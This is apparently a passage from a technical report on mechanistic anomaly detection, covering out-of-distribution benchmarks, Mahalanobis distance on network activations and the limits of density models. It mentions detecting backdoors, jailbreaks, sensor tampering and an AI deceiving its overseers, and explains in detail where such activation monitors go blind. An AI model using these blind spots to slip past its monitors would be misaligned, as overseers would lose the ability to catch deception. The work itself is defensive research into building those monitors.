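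Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, required detectors to tolerate covariate shift by accepting known classes in an unfamiliar style and flagging only new classes. In one of their three benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits, and the detector must also accept postal digits and photographs of house numbers. Adding these images cut the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.99 to 0.40 for detecting pictures of clothes and from 0.89 to 0.33 for detecting letters. In another benchmark, a network learns to diagnose COVID-19 from one source's chest X-rays, and the detector must also accept X-rays from two other sources. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.11 for detecting CT scans, which means it usually rated them as more normal than the X-rays.

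If the digits benchmark left out the house numbers and postal digits, a detector could do almost perfectly on it without recognising any content. A score based on the average and spread of first-layer activations, which mostly reflect visual style, exceeded an AUROC of 0.99 on every set of new classes. A high AUROC on this older kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to anything deeper than style.

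Later benchmarks separated semantic and covariate shift more carefully. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) included the full-spectrum task in a standard test suite because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts pictures into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, which gives 64 combinations instead of a single split between "in" and "out". The dataset in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) matches the styles of the known and new classes so that a detector cannot use style to separate them. These benchmarks label pictures by class and appearance but do not record how the network reached its answer, so they can expose a detector that reacts to style but cannot confirm that a detector reacts to mechanism.

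A detector can be right to accept unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, four confidence-based detectors also accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is if the aim is to recognise a new source. But by the full-spectrum standard, the detectors were right to accept any pairs the model still classified correctly, because the task and its three labels were the same.

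### When a new class uses an old mechanism

Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on what a network has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to recognise dogs, a cat belongs to a new class (semantic shift), but if it has learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat is just an unfamiliar animal (covariate shift). The training labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which kind of shift the cat represents.

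Li and colleagues created such a case by training a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showing it dogs. In the layer before the output, the activations for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class average relative to the usual spread, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. To classify its training images, the network had to learn what separates cats from airplanes and trucks, perhaps fur or legs, but it didn't need to learn what separates cats from dogs.

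A second network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so its uncertainty did not help detect the dogs either.

Under this report's definition, which concerns the network's outputs and not their correctness, the dog is not a mechanistic anomaly. It is an unusual input that the network processes with its usual mechanism. An explanation of why the network answers "cat" need only mention the features it responds to, and this explanation also applies to the dog. An explanation of why "cat" is the *correct* answer must add that everything with those features in the trusted set was a cat, and the dog is an exception to that pattern. A detector that found every mechanistic anomaly could therefore still miss a new class.

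Li and colleagues estimated how much any detector could recover from the activations by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both the known and the new data. Real detectors never get such labels. The researchers treat the oracle's error on held-out examples as irreducible, because no method can separate inputs whose activations are the same. On ImageNet-OOD, this error, measured as one minus the AUROC, was more than 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. Existing detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they also gave weight to activations irrelevant to the shift.

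The argument for an upper limit is sound, but the oracle only approximates that limit. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary between two groups, and the oracle uses only the layer before the output. Earlier layers may still distinguish dogs from cats even if the network later discards the difference. Someone with a few examples of the anomaly can run the same test on each layer to find out whether a detector failed because of its scoring rule or because it uses the wrong activations.

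Confidence-based detectors often do catch new classes. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this is because they respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A network learns features for ears, wheels and other parts of known objects. A new object activates fewer of these features, so the scores for all the known classes fall. If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should cause a false alarm, and placing a familiar object next to a new one should make the detector miss the new one. The detector could similarly miss the checkerboard patch because the airplane's own features are still in the picture.

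### Several kinds of shift, one score

Most detectors reduce each case to a single score, which is enough to raise an alarm but may not show what caused it. Jaziri and colleagues prove a limit on what can be learned from such a score. Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, get the same score. Moving some probability from $a$ to $b$ gives one new distribution, and moving it from $b$ to $a$ gives another. Neither move changes how often each score occurs, so no test based only on the score can distinguish the two new distributions from each other or from the original.

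This proves that some pairs of shifts are indistinguishable, but not that blurred pictures and new classes are such a pair. The same construction works against several scores used together, as long as different inputs can still match on every score. Whether more scores help in practice has to be tested experimentally.

DISC uses a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from ordinary data. It adds different amounts of noise to a picture, uses the model to remove it, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. A small classifier is then trained on the resulting list of numbers for each labelled picture to identify the type of shift.

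The normal data came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The unusual pictures were adversarially altered, flipped or partly blacked out, or showed butterflies or handwritten digits. Mahalanobis distance detected the unusual pictures slightly better than DISC, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.83, but it identified their type only 50% of the time, compared with 71% for DISC. Combining the scores of all the standard detectors also gave 71%, so most of the benefit on these pictures came from using several scores rather than from the diffusion model. The diffusion model did help on ImageNet, where DISC reached 62% and the combined detectors 34%.

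DISC treats each dataset or type of damage as its own category, so it learns to tell butterflies from digits even though both are semantic shifts. It can help explain why an input is unusual, but because it analyses the picture with a separate model, it gives no direct evidence of how the original classifier processed the input.

### When only the right answer changes

None of these detectors can detect pure concept shift, because their scores depend only on the input. If $P(x)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of scores. This is the limit from the previous section with $\delta = 0$, where the AUROC is 0.5. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends the result to scores pooled over a batch, provided the joint distribution of the whole batch stays the same. Otherwise, a change in how inputs vary together could reveal the shift.

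Sanderink tested this by pooling predicted errors over 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The pooled score had an AUROC of 0.955 when blur, noise and similar damage caused the shift. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, because identical images get identical scores. In a study of a model that ranks stocks, where the shift was not controlled, pooled scores identified bad trading days with an AUROC of about 0.55. An index based on how well the model's past rankings had performed reached 0.72.

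Detecting concept shift therefore takes outcomes or correct labels. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows how to use them to separate the two kinds of change. Let $Z$ record whether a labelled example comes from an older or a more recent batch. The information that the example carries about $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X).$$

The first part measures the change in the inputs and needs no labels. The second part is zero whenever $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, however much the inputs have changed. In simulated streams, a detector that used only inputs found covariate shift within 1,000 examples but missed every pure concept shift. Oda's monitor, which estimates both parts, found every change. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, it detected concept shift late by the same number of examples.

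The right response also depends on the type of shift. After one of the simulated concept shifts, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. After covariate shift, retraining with 2,000 new labels raised accuracy by 0.002.

If both kinds of change happen together, a detector without labels can detect that the inputs have changed, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out, but not that the correct answers have changed too. Even labels do not always show whether the answers have changed. With equal-sized batches, the two parts of Oda's formula add up to at most $\ln 2$, so if the old and new inputs barely overlap, the first part is close to $\ln 2$ and the second must be close to zero. A low second part then doesn't mean that the rule is unchanged, because there are hardly any shared inputs on which to compare the old and new answers. Oda's monitor reports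 such batches as incomparable.

Whether a shift counts as concept shift also depends on what the detector receives as $x$. In the Game of Life example, perfect fakes are a pure concept shift for a detector that reads only the sensors, because the readings are as common as before but no longer mean the same thing. They are not a pure concept shift for a model that also receives the starting grid, because its inputs change. Similarly, if the alcohol model's input included the date, a detector could flag the first day of the new law, though it might flag every other new day as well.

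## What does Mahalanobis distance measure when it is applied to activations?

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a set of reference data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, and engineers still use it to monitor machinery, as in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024). Researchers in OOD detection and AI safety commonly apply it to activations as a baseline. Whether it can recognise an unusual mechanism depends on which activation patterns increase the distance.

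### From trusted activations to a score

Each trusted example gives a vector $h$ of activations at one layer, with one number per unit. From these vectors the detector's builder calculates the average, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. A new case gets the score

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

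Many papers leave out the square root, which does not change how examples rank. The threshold can be the distance that 95% of held-out trusted examples fall below.

Suppose a layer has two units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation on the trusted set is 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D(a,b)^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab}{0.19}.$$

The point (2, 2) scores $\sqrt{0.8/0.19} \approx 2.05$, and the point (1, −1) scores $\sqrt{3.8/0.19} \approx 4.47$, even though (1, −1) is only half as far from the average in straight-line distance. It scores higher because its two units have moved in opposite directions, which they hardly ever do on trusted data. A detector that checked the units one at a time, like the widget factory's, would not flag this point, because each unit is just one standard deviation from its average.

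The same distance can be calculated one direction at a time. The trusted data have a variance of 1.9 along the line where both units rise together and 0.1 along the line where one rises as the other falls. The squared distance is the sum of the squared shift along each such direction divided by the variance in that direction, so a shift along the second line adds 19 times as much to it as an equal shift along the first.

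### When does a broken relation mean a different mechanism?

Because the network's weights are fixed, a relation between two units can break only if the input changes something that was constant or nearly constant on the trusted set. In the vault, one unit might be active when the diamond is present, and another when the network predicts a good shine reading. The second unit would also be active if the shine check always returned 5, but that never happens in the trusted programs, so the two units are active together there. When tampering activates the second unit without the first, the broken relation reflects a new reason for the output.

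Now suppose that one unit responds to wheels and another to roads. They are correlated because most photographs of cars include a road. A car in a field breaks this relation, but the classifier can still answer "car" because of the wheels. If the correlation and the activations are the same in the two cases, the distance is also the same. The covariance matrix contains no information about why two units are correlated or whether the output depends on the relation between them.

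Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the distance can detect anomalies mainly through directions that contribute little to the network's output. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they split the 512 directions of the last layer before the output by how much the training data varied along them. A classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. Yet Mahalanobis distance computed from those 503 directions alone distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as with all 512.

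A flag from this detector is therefore weak evidence that the network reached its answer in a new way. It is still some evidence, because a direction that barely varies on normal inputs may affect the output when an unusual input pushes the activations far along it. A backdoor could work like this. To test whether the unusual part of the activations affected the output, one can remove it and see whether the output changes.

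### One average or several

A classifier's activations tend to form a cluster for each class, so a single average can describe them badly. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version of Mahalanobis distance that became standard for neural networks. It gives each class its own average, uses the same covariance matrix for all classes, and measures the distance to the nearest average. This distance had an AUROC of 0.939 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.899 for softmax confidence.

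One justification for modeling the activations of each class as a Gaussian cluster with a shared covariance is that this model gives the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax classifier. That match doesn't show that the activations actually have this distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi got almost exactly the same AUROC with a single mean for all the data instead of one per class. This is convenient for mechanistic anomaly detection because the trusted set often has no classes.

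Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues applied the method to Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021). They fine-tuned a Transformer called RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds, then tested whether the distance could pick out requests of other kinds. Its AUROC was 0.984, compared with 0.971 for softmax confidence. The mistakes included accepting "read my friend's text message" as a known kind, because the assistant had a category for sending text messages but none for reading them. This may be another case of the model processing a new class with an old mechanism.

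Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant for such close cases. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a background term,

$$\min_k \left( D_k(h)^2 - D_0(h)^2 \right),$$

where $D_k$ is the distance from class $k$ and $D_0$ is the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both terms and cancel out. On the same assistant requests, this raised the AUROC of BERT, a language model that the researchers had not fine-tuned for the task, from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning it gave no benefit (0.976, against 0.979 for the plain distance). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant directions. If the trusted set has only one class, the two terms are identical and every case scores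 zero, so the method needs either classes or a separate background dataset.

### Layers and tokens

Lee and colleagues measured the distance at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum. They learned the weights from images labelled as normal or OOD, which isn't possible without knowing what the anomalies will look like. The weighted sum and a small adjustment to the input raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.939 to 0.991. When they tuned the method on adversarially altered images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.955. The same change lowered it from 0.984 to 0.844 for a similar network trained on CIFAR-100. Some of the method's reported performance therefore depends on tuning it with examples of the anomalies.

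In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activations, so the builder must also choose which tokens to use. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt. *LPDS* (2026) averages over a whole response to measure how far it lies from correct responses to variants of the same problem. But in a 100-token response, an unusual value at one token shifts the average by only a hundredth of that value's deviation.

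The best layer isn't obvious in advance either. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, the signs of a backdoor were clearest in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2. The method therefore monitors the change in activations from each layer to the next and combines the resulting distances. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers using held-out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, so it again requires examples of what it is meant to detect.

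A detector that scores each layer separately and adds up the distances will miss a broken relation between layers if the activations within each layer look ordinary. Joining the layers into one vector solves this but makes the covariance matrix much harder to estimate.

### More dimensions than data

One layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 units, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 or fewer trusted examples, the matrix has no inverse, because the examples do not vary in some directions. Even with 5,000 trusted examples, if the activations are Gaussian, the average squared distance of a new normal case is about 5.5 times that of the examples used to estimate the matrix. A threshold based on those examples would flag nearly every new case, so the threshold should be set using held-out data.

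Several methods make the estimate more stable. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a constant, $\lambda$, to every unit's variance. *TrajGuard* keeps only the directions with the most variance and uses shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* ignores correlations within each layer and divides each unit's shift by that unit's standard deviation. All these choices can change what the detector responds to, as the two-unit example shows.

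| Version of the distance | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance matrix | 2.05 | 4.47 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ added to each variance | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| $\lambda = 1$ added to each variance | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| Highest-variance direction only | 2.05 | 0 |
| Correlations ignored | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In the last three rows, the point with the broken relation gets the lower score.

The circuit from the first section is an extreme case. If a detector records both maxima and $b$, and its trusted set contains only usual acceptances, the three numbers are always equal and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) reports that this often happens with activations and uses a pseudo-inverse instead. But the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the trusted data never vary, so the detector would ignore the only sign that (700, 699, 700) is a coincidence. If $\lambda = 0.01$ is added to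 each variance instead, the coincidence scores about 8.2, and no usual acceptance scores above 3.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the coincidence scores about 0.9, well within the normal range, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines how small a break the detector can find.

Real activations are also often far from Gaussian, which more data would not fix. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths of activation vectors in many image networks vary much more than the Gaussian model allows. In one such network, inputs with short vectors got low scores whether or not they were OOD, so many OOD pictures passed as normal. Müller and Hein therefore divide every vector by its length first. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal pictures, this reduced the share of OOD pictures accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 networks. It helped all but three of them, and in two of those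 three the lengths already roughly fit the Gaussian model. However, the method can no longer detect an anomaly that affects only the length of the vector.

### Which directions matter?

Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which trusted data vary least. This helped Kamoi and Kobayashi detect images of house numbers, which differed from the trusted data along those directions. Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the normal data were CIFAR-100 images and the new classes came from CIFAR-10. The two sets differed along the 120 directions with the most variance. They were similar along the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75. Relative Mahalanobis distance raised it to 0.81.

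Li and colleagues measured how much such irrelevant directions hurt detection. They took four image networks trained on ImageNet-1K and found the main directions of variation in the normal and OOD activations combined, which a real detector could not do. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision Transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle classifier, which was trained on labelled OOD examples. Choosing the number of directions by the test result somewhat overstates the improvement, but probably not by 10 points with only four options. Relative distance, which relies on normal data to estimate the relevant directions, made little difference on these Transformers or lowered performance.

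The most useful directions also depended on the anomaly. In one of the Transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting pictures of textures and pictures of plants and animals from another collection. A builder without examples of an anomaly therefore can't rely on directions chosen for a different one. This makes a low score hard to interpret, because the activations may contain no sign of the anomaly, or the sign may be obscured by thousands of irrelevant differences.

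According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Mahalanobis distance on activations was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark that covers seven kinds of failure in language models. This shows that activations differ when these failures occur, but it doesn't show whether the distance responds to the mechanism or to the content of the prompts.

A builder who has no examples of the anomaly may still know which property of the output matters. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to choose which directions in the activations to measure. Their quirky models answer correctly in some contexts and by a fixed faulty rule in others. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on trusted examples to predict the correct answer, then applied Mahalanobis distance to the probes' outputs. The probes reduce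 the thousands of activations at each layer to one number related to the answer.

On the trusted examples, the model's answer is correct. When the model follows the faulty rule, probes in the middle layers usually still indicate the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes indicate the model's own answer. A disagreement between layers is therefore evidence about how the model produced its answer. Mallen and colleagues used only easy questions as the trusted set. They warn that a threshold chosen on easy questions may be hard to apply to difficult ones, since the detector should also accept difficult questions that the model answers truthfully.

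## Would a perfect density model of the activations catch every mechanistic anomaly?

Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as one Gaussian cluster, or one per class, but real activations often don't have that shape. A more flexible density model can fit their actual shape. It estimates how much probability per unit of volume the trusted distribution puts around each point, and a detector built on it flags cases where this density is low.

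The argument that a perfect density model would catch every mechanistic anomaly starts from the fact that a network computes its output from its activations. If it reaches an output in a different way, some activations must differ, and a model that gave the exact probability of each activation pattern on trusted data should detect the change. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's research, described a similar intuition that an AI's activations should differ systematically between doing a task and deceiving its overseers. He also gave two reasons why outlier detection on activations might fail. It may give every direction equal weight, although some matter far more to the model's behaviour. It may also detect only anomalies that are a linear function of the activations, and miss one that appears in, say, the product of three of them. A perfect density model would solve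 the second problem, because it captures every kind of relation between activations, but not the first.

### Mixtures and flows

A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussian clusters, each with its own weight, average and covariance matrix:

$$p(h) = \sum_k w_k \, \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

With enough clusters it can approximate almost any density, but in thousands of dimensions "enough" may be far too many to fit.

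A normalizing flow learns an invertible function $f$ that turns the data into a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of a point is then

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(f(h)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $h$. Many flows build $f$ from coupling layers. Each layer splits the vector in two, leaves one half unchanged, and scales and shifts each number in the other half by amounts that neural networks compute from the unchanged half. Because that half is unchanged, one can recompute the scales and shifts and reverse the step. The correction term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Training adjusts the networks to maximize the average log-density of the training data.

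Density thresholds had some early success. *Density of States Estimation* (2020) recounts an experiment with 16-dimensional features in which a model fitted to four classes flagged examples of a fifth as outliers. But when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, it gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and held-out CIFAR-10 pictures 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per picture, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in density. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

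Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the failure to flows learning mostly how neighbouring pixels are correlated, not what the picture shows. Activations in later layers contain less pixel detail, so they might suit flows better. However, EleutherAI, an AI research group, got generally poor results when it scored a language model's activations by the simple density at a flow's output. Better training might fix such failures, but the objections that follow apply even if the density model is exact.

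### Activations add no information

Suppose the detector receives everything: the input $x$ and the activations at every layer. Call this full record $a(x)$. Activations depend only on the input, so each input produces exactly one record, and each record contains the input that produced it. Let $p$ be the distribution of normal cases and $q$ the distribution of anomalous ones. For discrete inputs such as text, a record is exactly as probable as its input, so

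$$\frac{q(a(x))}{p(a(x))} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The likelihood ratio also stays the same for continuous inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking cases by this ratio catches the largest possible share of anomalies at every false-alarm rate. The best possible detector using all the activations is therefore no better than the best possible detector using the input alone.

Activations can still make the ratio much easier to learn. In the vault dataset, a program's text determines whether the diamond gets stolen, but finding out requires working through what the code does. If the network has already computed the result and stored it in one unit, a simple detector can use it.

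A single layer may also lose information. If every anomalous input is at least possible under $p$, the ratio at a layer with activations $h$ is an average over the normal inputs that produce those activations:

$$\frac{q(h)}{p(h)} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[ \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \,\middle|\, h(x) = h \right].$$

If a layer gives a normal input and an anomalous one the same activations, even a perfect density model of that layer will assign them the same density and so cannot tell them apart.

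For the circuit in the first section, an exact density model of the inputs did no better than chance. A model of the full record does no better, since each record has the same probability as its triple. Suppose instead that the trusted distribution is uniform over all the triples the circuit accepts, including the coincidences, and that the detector uses only the number $\max(a,b) - b$. This number is 0 in 99.85% of the accepted triples, and no other value occurs more than about once in 335,000. Its density separates the coincidences from the usual acceptances with an AUROC of 1.

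The detector improved because it discarded almost all of its information. The full record gives irrelevant differences between triples as much weight as the relevant one, which is another form of Neyman's first problem. But the builder has to know why the circuit usually accepts to choose $\max(a,b) - b$.

### The missing half of the ratio

The best score depends on both $p$ and $q$, but a density model of trusted data provides only $p$. Li and colleagues give an example with normal data from a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best score is $x$, since larger values are more likely to be anomalies. Scoring by the true density of the normal data makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious. A model that wrongly centres the normal data on −2 does better, because its density falls as $x$ increases over nearly all the values that occur.

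The AUROCs below follow from the formula for the bell curve. The right-hand column shows the results when the anomalies lie on the other side.

| Score | Anomalies centred on 2 | Anomalies centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| True density, centred on 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Wrong density, centred on −2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.921 | 0.921 |

The wrong model does well only when its error happens to make the anomaly easier to detect. A builder who doesn't know $q$ can't tell whether the error will help detection or badly hurt it.

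*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that almost any score based only on the distribution of normal data does no better than chance against some anomalies. In one of its examples, the normal data are pairs of independent numbers, each following a standard bell curve. The anomalies have the same distribution of distances from the centre, but all lie on the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. The density of the normal data depends only on distance from the centre, so using it to detect these anomalies gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the two numbers were activations, an exact density model could not detect a new mechanism that made two previously independent units equal in this way.

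They also found a case with images where a worse density model detected anomalies better. To get normal data with a known density, they sampled from a trained flow, then trained a second flow on 40,000 of those samples. The second flow fitted the data less well than the first, whose density was exact by construction. Yet the second flow detected photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact density.

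Li and colleagues got a similar result on activations. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, the density model behind the standard Mahalanobis distance, to the last-layer features of an image network. They then blended its covariance matrix step by step into the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The mixture fitted normal data worse at each step, but it detected the new classes in ImageNet-OOD better. In flows of different sizes trained on celebrity photographs, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures rose at first as the fit improved, then fell.

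None of these mixtures was close to a perfect model, so the experiment shows only that a better fit doesn't always improve detection. The result also doesn't carry over directly to mechanistic anomalies, because the test cases were new classes. When an anomaly breaks a relation between units, ignoring their correlations can make detection worse, as in the two-unit example from the previous section.

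### The same activations in other units

Density has a further weakness, which the likelihood ratio does not share: it depends on the scale on which the detector records the data. Suppose a unit's activation $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2h$ on the trusted set. An activation of 0.1 then has a ninth of the density of 0.9 and looks more suspicious. Another builder might record $h^2$ or $h^4$ instead. No information is lost, since anyone can recover $h$ by taking a root. But an invertible function $f$ changes the density to

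$$p_Z(f(h)) = \frac{p(h)}{|f'(h)|},$$

because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space.

| Recorded quantity | Density at $h = 0.1$ | Density at $h = 0.9$ | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| $h^2$ | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| $h^4$ | 50 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

All three densities are exact, and they rank the same two cases in three different ways.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, for data whose density is positive everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. Even if the new coordinates must follow a fixed distribution, such as the standard Gaussian of a flow, in two or more dimensions there is always a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

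A linear change of coordinates multiplies every density by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Uneven stretching can change the ranking, and some ordinary design choices cause it. For example, a unit's values before and after a sigmoid carry the same information, but detectors built on them can rank cases differently.

The factor $|f'(h)|$ appears in both densities of a likelihood ratio and cancels, so Le Lan and Dinh regard ratios as more promising. But a ratio needs a background distribution, which is an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Using a plain density score also involves a guess, because it gives the same ranking as a ratio with a uniform background. For activations, the assumption is that anomalies are spread evenly over activation space, in whatever coordinates the builder recorded. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe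 about OOD detection*, also argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled method and not just a patch for poor density models.

### Too normal to be typical

A distribution's density can be highest at a point where samples almost never fall. One layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. In a Gaussian with that many independent dimensions, each with variance 1, the density is highest at the mean, where it is about $10^{889}$ times that of an ordinary sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ away from the mean, because there is far more volume at that distance. An activation vector at the mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of 0 but still look unlike any trusted example.

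Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as an explanation for the house numbers. Their test flags a case if

$$\left| -\log p(h) - H \right| > \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and held-out data determine $\epsilon$. The test therefore catches cases whose density is suspiciously high as well as those whose density is low. For a batch, it averages $-\log p$ over all the cases first.

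A typicality test can catch the broken instrument from the first section, which returns 0.1 every time although normal readings follow a bell curve. For a single reading of 0.1, $-\log p$ is only 0.7 standard deviations from its expected value, but the average of $-\log p$ over 100 such readings is 7 standard deviations away. Catching the fault this way requires an offline detector that has information about which readings belong together.

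The test still uses the density, so its result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the builder records $h^2$ in the example above, every case has density 1 and counts as perfectly typical. Typicality also depends on which summary of the data one checks. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the centre looks extreme when judged by distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues point out that it looks ordinary when judged by the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for normal samples too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that typicality tests succeed on images mainly because they compensate for errors in the fitted density.

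### Rare is not the same as abnormal

ARC proposed a toy problem in which a density model can flag a picture made in the usual way and miss one made in an unusual way. A program turns 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a detector network fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually the program has drawn a square there, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. A density model of the finished pictures would assign a low density to a huge square that the program drew in the usual way, if such squares are rare, but a high density to four lines that form a square of ordinary size. Modelling the full record, including the bits, does not solve this, because if all strings of bits are equally likely, every record has the same probability, $2^{-10000}$.

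A perfect density model catches every anomaly if anomalous cases never occur in the trusted distribution and never produce the same record as a trusted case. Anomalous cases then have a density of exactly zero, which no change of coordinates can raise. Zhang and colleagues think this is the realistic assumption for images, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 however many pictures they drew. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical, noting that even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the distribution of normal data.

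For mechanistic anomalies the assumption is more plausible than usual, because the trusted set is meant to contain only normal behaviour. Two problems remain. The first is that a nearly perfect model may not be good enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a million equally likely normal cases and 10,000 anomalous ones that should have probability zero. If a fitted model assigns 1% of the total probability to the anomalies, each anomaly becomes slightly more probable than each normal case. The average log-probability of normal data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, a difference the model's builder could easily overlook.

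The other problem remains even with an exact model, because everything else outside the trusted distribution also has a density of zero. In the tampering datasets, that includes real successes involving actions that are missing from the trusted examples. In Xu's example, it includes the sum of two unusually large numbers. These harmless cases have the same density as the fakes, so using density to catch every fake also means flagging everything else outside the trusted distribution.

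### Could relations between layers do better?

These arguments concern what density can guarantee, and a density model may work well without a guarantee. Le Lan and Dinh deliberately chose coordinates that make density misleading, whereas training shapes a network's activations to be useful for its task. If two mechanisms produce widely separated activations, most reasonable scores will distinguish them. Experimental results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none did so across all models and tasks.

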